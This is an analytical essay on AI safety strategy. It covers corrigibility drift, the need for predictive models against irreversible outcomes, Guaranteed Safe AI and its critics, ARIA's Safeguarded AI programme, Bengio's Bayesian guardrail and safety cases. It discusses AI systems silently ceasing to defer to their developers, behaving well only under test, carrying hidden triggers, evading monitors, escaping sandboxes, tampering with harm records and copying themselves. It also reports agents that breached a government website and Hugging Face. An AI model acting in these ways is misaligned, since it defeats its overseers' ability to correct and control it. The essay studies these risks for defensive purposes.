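The main counterargument comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and closely resembles Millidge's induction. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his argument that an agent that inherits a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally build successors that share the distortion or make it worse. A corrigible agent, by contrast, wants its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that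 the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano therefore expects a range of nearby, imperfect starting points to lead towards better alignment, as the sides of a ravine guide a walker along the bottom, provided the system does not jump to a different part of the landscape.

If Christiano is right, the example's growth factor of 1.1 is wrong for corrigible systems. With a factor of 0.9 and a drift of 1, a deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 10, even if the developers do nothing, because the AI corrects itself. This depends mainly on whether the AI remains disposed to correct itself as it becomes more capable.

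Gillen expects that an AI often won't warn its developers before it stops deferring to them. It might defer out of something like habit, then examine and discard that habit once it can reflect on its own goals. Until then it has nothing to report, and by the time it does, it no longer wants to. A commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice the change partway through and warn its developers. Gillen agreed that this could happen in some cases, for instance if the AI gradually realizes how much its overseer doesn't know. Another commenter noted that people usually change their habits slowly and often lose a religious faith in stages. Gillen found the comparison with faith reasonable, but expects a capable AI to change faster than a person because it would have more ways to modify itself.

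The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly a system could lose corrigibility. A gradual loss would give developers some rounds of feedback in which to notice and respond, but a sudden one would not. Engineers who can reach a space probe only by radio face a similar problem. They can fix almost any software mistake as long as the probe accepts updates, but if they upload a version that ignores the radio, they can't replace it. Testing each version first on a copy of the probe on the ground protects them only to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

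## The case that avoiding AI catastrophe needs a predictive model

Engineers can't repair a space probe that ignores the radio, so they have to foresee that fault before they upload the software that contains it. The same reasoning, applied to advanced AI, gives an argument against relying on correction:

1. Some outcomes of advanced AI would be irreversible.
2. People can't learn to avoid an irreversible outcome by entering it and seeing what happens.
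3. The last moment at which they can still avoid it may come before any visible harm.
4. Therefore, anyone who is to avoid such outcomes reliably has to predict them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for existential risks, which would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because nobody gets to learn from the first error. People's habits for coping with danger, he writes, come from long experience with hazards such as poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics. These have happened many times, and the survivors could adjust.

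Some outcomes would be irreversible, most obviously extinction. On a smaller scale, a developer who publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. People disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and this argument doesn't settle that.

The conclusion also assumes that prediction is the only alternative to learning from the disaster itself or waiting for harm. Luck is another, but it is unreliable. Copying another system's judgements can also work, but then that system has to make the predictions. Natural selection has given many animals an aversion to poisons they have never tasted, but only because other animals ate those poisons and died. Selection can work this way within a species because it has many members, but it can't work this way on humanity as a whole because there is only one.

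The conclusion requires only some prediction, not a detailed forecast. For example, a farmer who fences off a cliff has to know where the cliff is, but doesn't need to know which sheep would have fallen.

### Learning without a disaster

People can learn something about a catastrophe from near misses. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October 2026 that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them. He referred to the OpenAI agent that had entered an Australian government website. That incident did limited harm, but governments can use it to prepare for worse ones.

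The likelihood of a catastrophe is harder to estimate from near misses. Suppose agents have escaped their test environments 30 times without causing a catastrophe. Even if the escapes were independent and equally dangerous, the risk of catastrophe per escape could be almost 10 per cent. The record is an even poorer guide if the next agent is much more capable than the earlier ones.

Engineers can also use the failure rates of a system's parts to estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends doing this with fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of faults that would cause an accident. If an agent escapes its sandbox in one run in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in 100, an undetected escape happens once in 10,000 runs, provided the two failures are independent. But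 an agent skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to evade the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, an undetected escape happens once in 200 runs. The failure rates can come from harmless tests, but the diagram and the assumption of independence amount to a predictive model.

Tests of a system before release have a similar limit. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, although 95 per cent confidence in that would take about three million miles without a failure. The estimate may also stop being valid if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Feedback works well for such failures, since a developer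 can usually fix them before they do lasting damage.

Dalrymple and colleagues also use the history of bridges to argue for theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers understood the theory better. But engineers could develop and check that theory partly because so many bridges had collapsed and the profession had survived. The example therefore supports the value of prediction, but it doesn't show that anyone can make good predictions without failures to learn from.

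### Whether a warning comes in time

The car 30 m from the wall was still undamaged, but it could no longer stop in time. An AI system could also reach a state where harm is unavoidable without anyone noticing, if it recognized tests and behaved well in them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing can't easily rule this out, because testing relies on the test inputs resembling those the system will meet in use. In the extreme case, someone could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find.

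A slow catastrophe can still pass a point of no return unnoticed, although one that does visible harm along the way would leave room for correction. Suppose a power plant hands its control room over to an AI system, and each year 8 per cent of the remaining operators who can run the plant by hand leave. Running it by hand takes at least half of the original number. After eight years 51 per cent remain, and after nine years 47 per cent. If training replacements takes three years, the owners have to begin within about five years of the handover, when two-thirds of the operators are still there and the plant is working normally.

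The slow version is less dangerous than a sudden one because the owners can count the operators every year and change their minds. They still have to work out from those counts when to act, because nothing breaks in the year they lose their last chance to do so.

### Bounds and the option to stop

People who can't forecast what an agent will do may still be able to limit its effects. Baheri and Wei certified a filter using logs and a list of possible results for each tool call, without any model of the AI behind it. But their certificate doesn't cover environments that respond differently depending on which agent is acting. A file system deletes a file the same way whoever gives the command, while a person may follow a bad suggestion from a persuasive assistant and ignore the same suggestion from a clumsy one. Logs of the clumsy assistant therefore can't be used to certify a filter for the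 persuasive one.

The certificate also assumes that the agent can stop safely at any moment. If this were true of every AI system, people would need to predict very little, because they could halt a system before any action whose effects they didn't understand. But halting isn't enough in at least three situations.

Switching off an AI system may be unsafe if its task has to continue. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it isn't safe to switch off the controller of a self-driving car while the car is moving, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. The same applies to an AI that balances a power grid. The backup has to be ready before anyone needs it, and somebody has to know which states it works from, information that the monitor of a safety filter also requires.

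A command to halt reaches only the machines its sender controls, and copies of the system may be running elsewhere. Suppose 500 copies are running on other people's computers, and the owners have a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that they stop all 500 is only about 8 per cent. If a surviving copy can make more, stopping the others achieves little.

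Finally, the harm may continue after the system halts. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the stranger still has the password after the agent halts, so the halt has to come before the irreversible action.

Developers can make halting more dependable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware with a remote switch, or hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. They also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes verification easier because it has to cover less time. Someone still has to establish that stopping at the end of the period would be safe.

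### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues put a predictive model at the centre of their proposal. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

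One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Its world model would relate DNA sequences to disease, and its specification would set a limit on the risk of harm from any sequence. The machine would make only sequences that the verifier had approved.

Each component can be weak or strong. The table shows an example from near each end of their scales.

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
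|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | a model that somebody has proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | a rule in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | a complete formal statement of everything people might want |
| Verifier | improvised tests | a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

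They don't expect every project to reach the right-hand column. A single system can also mix levels, for instance with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

A proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for carrying the model's errors over to the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

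(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, that is 90 per cent for 100 steps and 14 per cent for 2,000. The value of ε can't be derived from the proof and has to come from evidence about the world.

People are among the hardest things to model. The world model can list everything a person might do, without probabilities, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier then has to prove safety for every item on the list. For a pedestrian, the list might contain every direction and every speed up to 3 m/s. Bajcsy and Fisac treat a chatbot's user in much the same way, and in both cases someone has to decide what to leave off the list.

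Dalrymple and colleagues expect a world model to be easier to understand than the AI it constrains, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The proofs might be extremely long, but people wouldn't have to read them, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them. AI could write the proofs. To keep that AI harmless, Dalrymple and colleagues would train it only on mathematics and computer science and let it act only by submitting statements to a proof checker.

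### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that better provers won't help much, because a proof is about symbols, and the hardest work is showing beforehand that those symbols match the world.

Dickson's example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of bugs. They had proved nothing about the landing itself or the effect of a defective transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure. By those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

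Biology is much further from a usable world model. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens demanding such a simulation to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

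Even a correct model would need data about the initial state of the system it models. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For a chatbot, it isn't clear whose brains the model would need to cover, because a reply might end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world. The effect of an output also depends on how people use it, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

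Dickson also asks how a buyer could tell that the DNA machine on the bench is the one the proof describes and has no hidden back door or manufacturing fault. That would take repeated physical inspections, which someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't do.

A commenter replied that the essay attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. A DNA synthesis machine could provably block the production of certain known pathogens without predicting how every possible sequence would affect the body. This is a good defence of such a machine, but a list of known pathogens doesn't cover a new one that an AI has designed.

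Dickson may also overstate the advocates' claim when he writes that they expect failure rates of zero. The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes upper limits on the probability of harm, and Dickson himself finds it much more reasonable to use models for rough estimates. The remaining disagreement is about whether an upper limit can be reliable when a capable adversary is looking for the model's mistakes.

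Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model accurately.

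The point about making assumptions explicit is convincing, but the one about dangerous plans doesn't fully account for the attacker's advantage. A homeowner has to know that every window is locked to keep out a burglar who only has to know about one that isn't. An AI's knowledge of the world might also be spread over billions of parameters in a form that nobody can read or check.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes some progress in reading such knowledge. An automated method turned a neural network that had learned to add numbers into an ordinary program, and its developers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The speaker, who calls this a toy example, concludes that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it bans drugs without them. The comparison with drugs supports Dickson more than it seems to, because drug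 safety bounds come from clinical trials, not proofs. The proof also relied on an exact definition of addition, and "harm" has no such definition.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first leader. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis, that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million, and nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for particular uses. One team is working on AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across the power grid. Grid operators haven't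 adopted the learning method it uses because the method lacked safety guarantees.

The programme has since narrowed. ARIA's official page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a focus on mathematical tools for checking AI and software, with cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA redirected its efforts away from Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part of the original plan, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is now programme director. In September 2026 ARIA opened a call for a few more projects, with a deadline of 31 October.

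Narrowing the programme to cybersecurity avoids the problem that critics consider hardest, because much of what a designer has to model there is itself software. It is also consistent with *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. The narrower programme could still produce useful protection, but it will provide less evidence about whether anyone can model people and societies well enough.

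### Bounding harm over many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories at once instead of requiring a single correct world model. The guardrail blocks an action if a plausible theory predicts too high a risk.

They compare the theories to members of a committee, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' forecasts, it may miss a danger that only the right member sees. If it always uses the most worried member's forecast, its estimate can't be lower than the true risk, but a single absurd theory could block everything. The guardrail therefore excludes theories that the evidence has made too implausible.

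To do this, it ranks the theories by their posterior probability, which is their probability after the observations Z so far. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory, before any observations. If α is smaller than δP(i*), then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, true theory, Z) ≤ max over kept theories i of P(harm | x, theory i, Z)

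for every situation and proposed action x, at all times.

The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a Bayesian learner's posterior for the true theory never falls below δP(i*), however long the learner observes. In that case, the posterior always stays above α. Since all the posteriors add up to 1, the true theory always passes the test, and the maximum includes its forecast.

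Suppose there are three theories with posteriors of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Under them, the risk of an action is 0.1, 1 and 40 per cent respectively. The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 4.4 per cent. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 40 per cent. With α = 0.2, it drops the least probable theory and estimates the risk at 1 per cent, which is far too low if the dropped theory is true.

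The guarantee can require a very small α. If there are a million theories with equal priors and δ is 1 per cent, α has to be below 1 in 100 million, so the guardrail may have to act on a theory with almost no support. Another version of the result doesn't need α, but it requires independent observations and holds only after some unknown number of them. An agent's observations aren't independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

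All of this assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. That prior is knowledge the learner at the untried door lacked. If the guardrail gives both theories about the door equal weight, it stops the learner from opening it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten slot machines, where a payout above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the game. The agent had to work out which of 1,024 possible reward rules applied, and could play up to 25 times. With a small α, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions, but it rejected almost every machine, so the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, its results were similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the theories, which lacks the first guardrail's guarantee.

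With 1,024 equally likely rules, a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, so the guarantee applies only when the guardrail is extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. They also don't yet know how to compute the posteriors for realistic theories. A neural network could estimate them, but an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

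The guardrail also has to learn about harm from a record. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the agent tampers with the record, the data will fit the wrong theory better. The guardrail therefore has to prevent the first act of tampering without an example to learn from. With a small enough α, it will probably still be keeping both theories at that point, and it can block the action if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

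### Safety cases

A safety case is a less demanding way to record a prediction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative one for advanced AI. They would accept evidence from tests as well as from theory.

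*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under internal evaluation, so a safety case required only for release would have come too late. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

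To make a safety case for a training run, developers have to make predictions about a model that doesn't exist yet. They must predict which dangerous abilities the training could produce, what the model could access while it trains, and whether tests would reveal those abilities before the model could use them. They must also show that staff could stop the run and anything it had started. They can base their predictions on smaller models and earlier stages of the same run, if they can justify the extrapolation.

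Developers can also check the predictions during training. For example, a developer might predict that a model won't pass a certain hacking test in the first half of its training, and test it every week. If the model passes a quarter of the way through, the safety case has failed and the run should stop. This uses feedback to correct the prediction, but it is safe only if the model can't cause a catastrophe between tests, which the safety case has to establish before the run begins.
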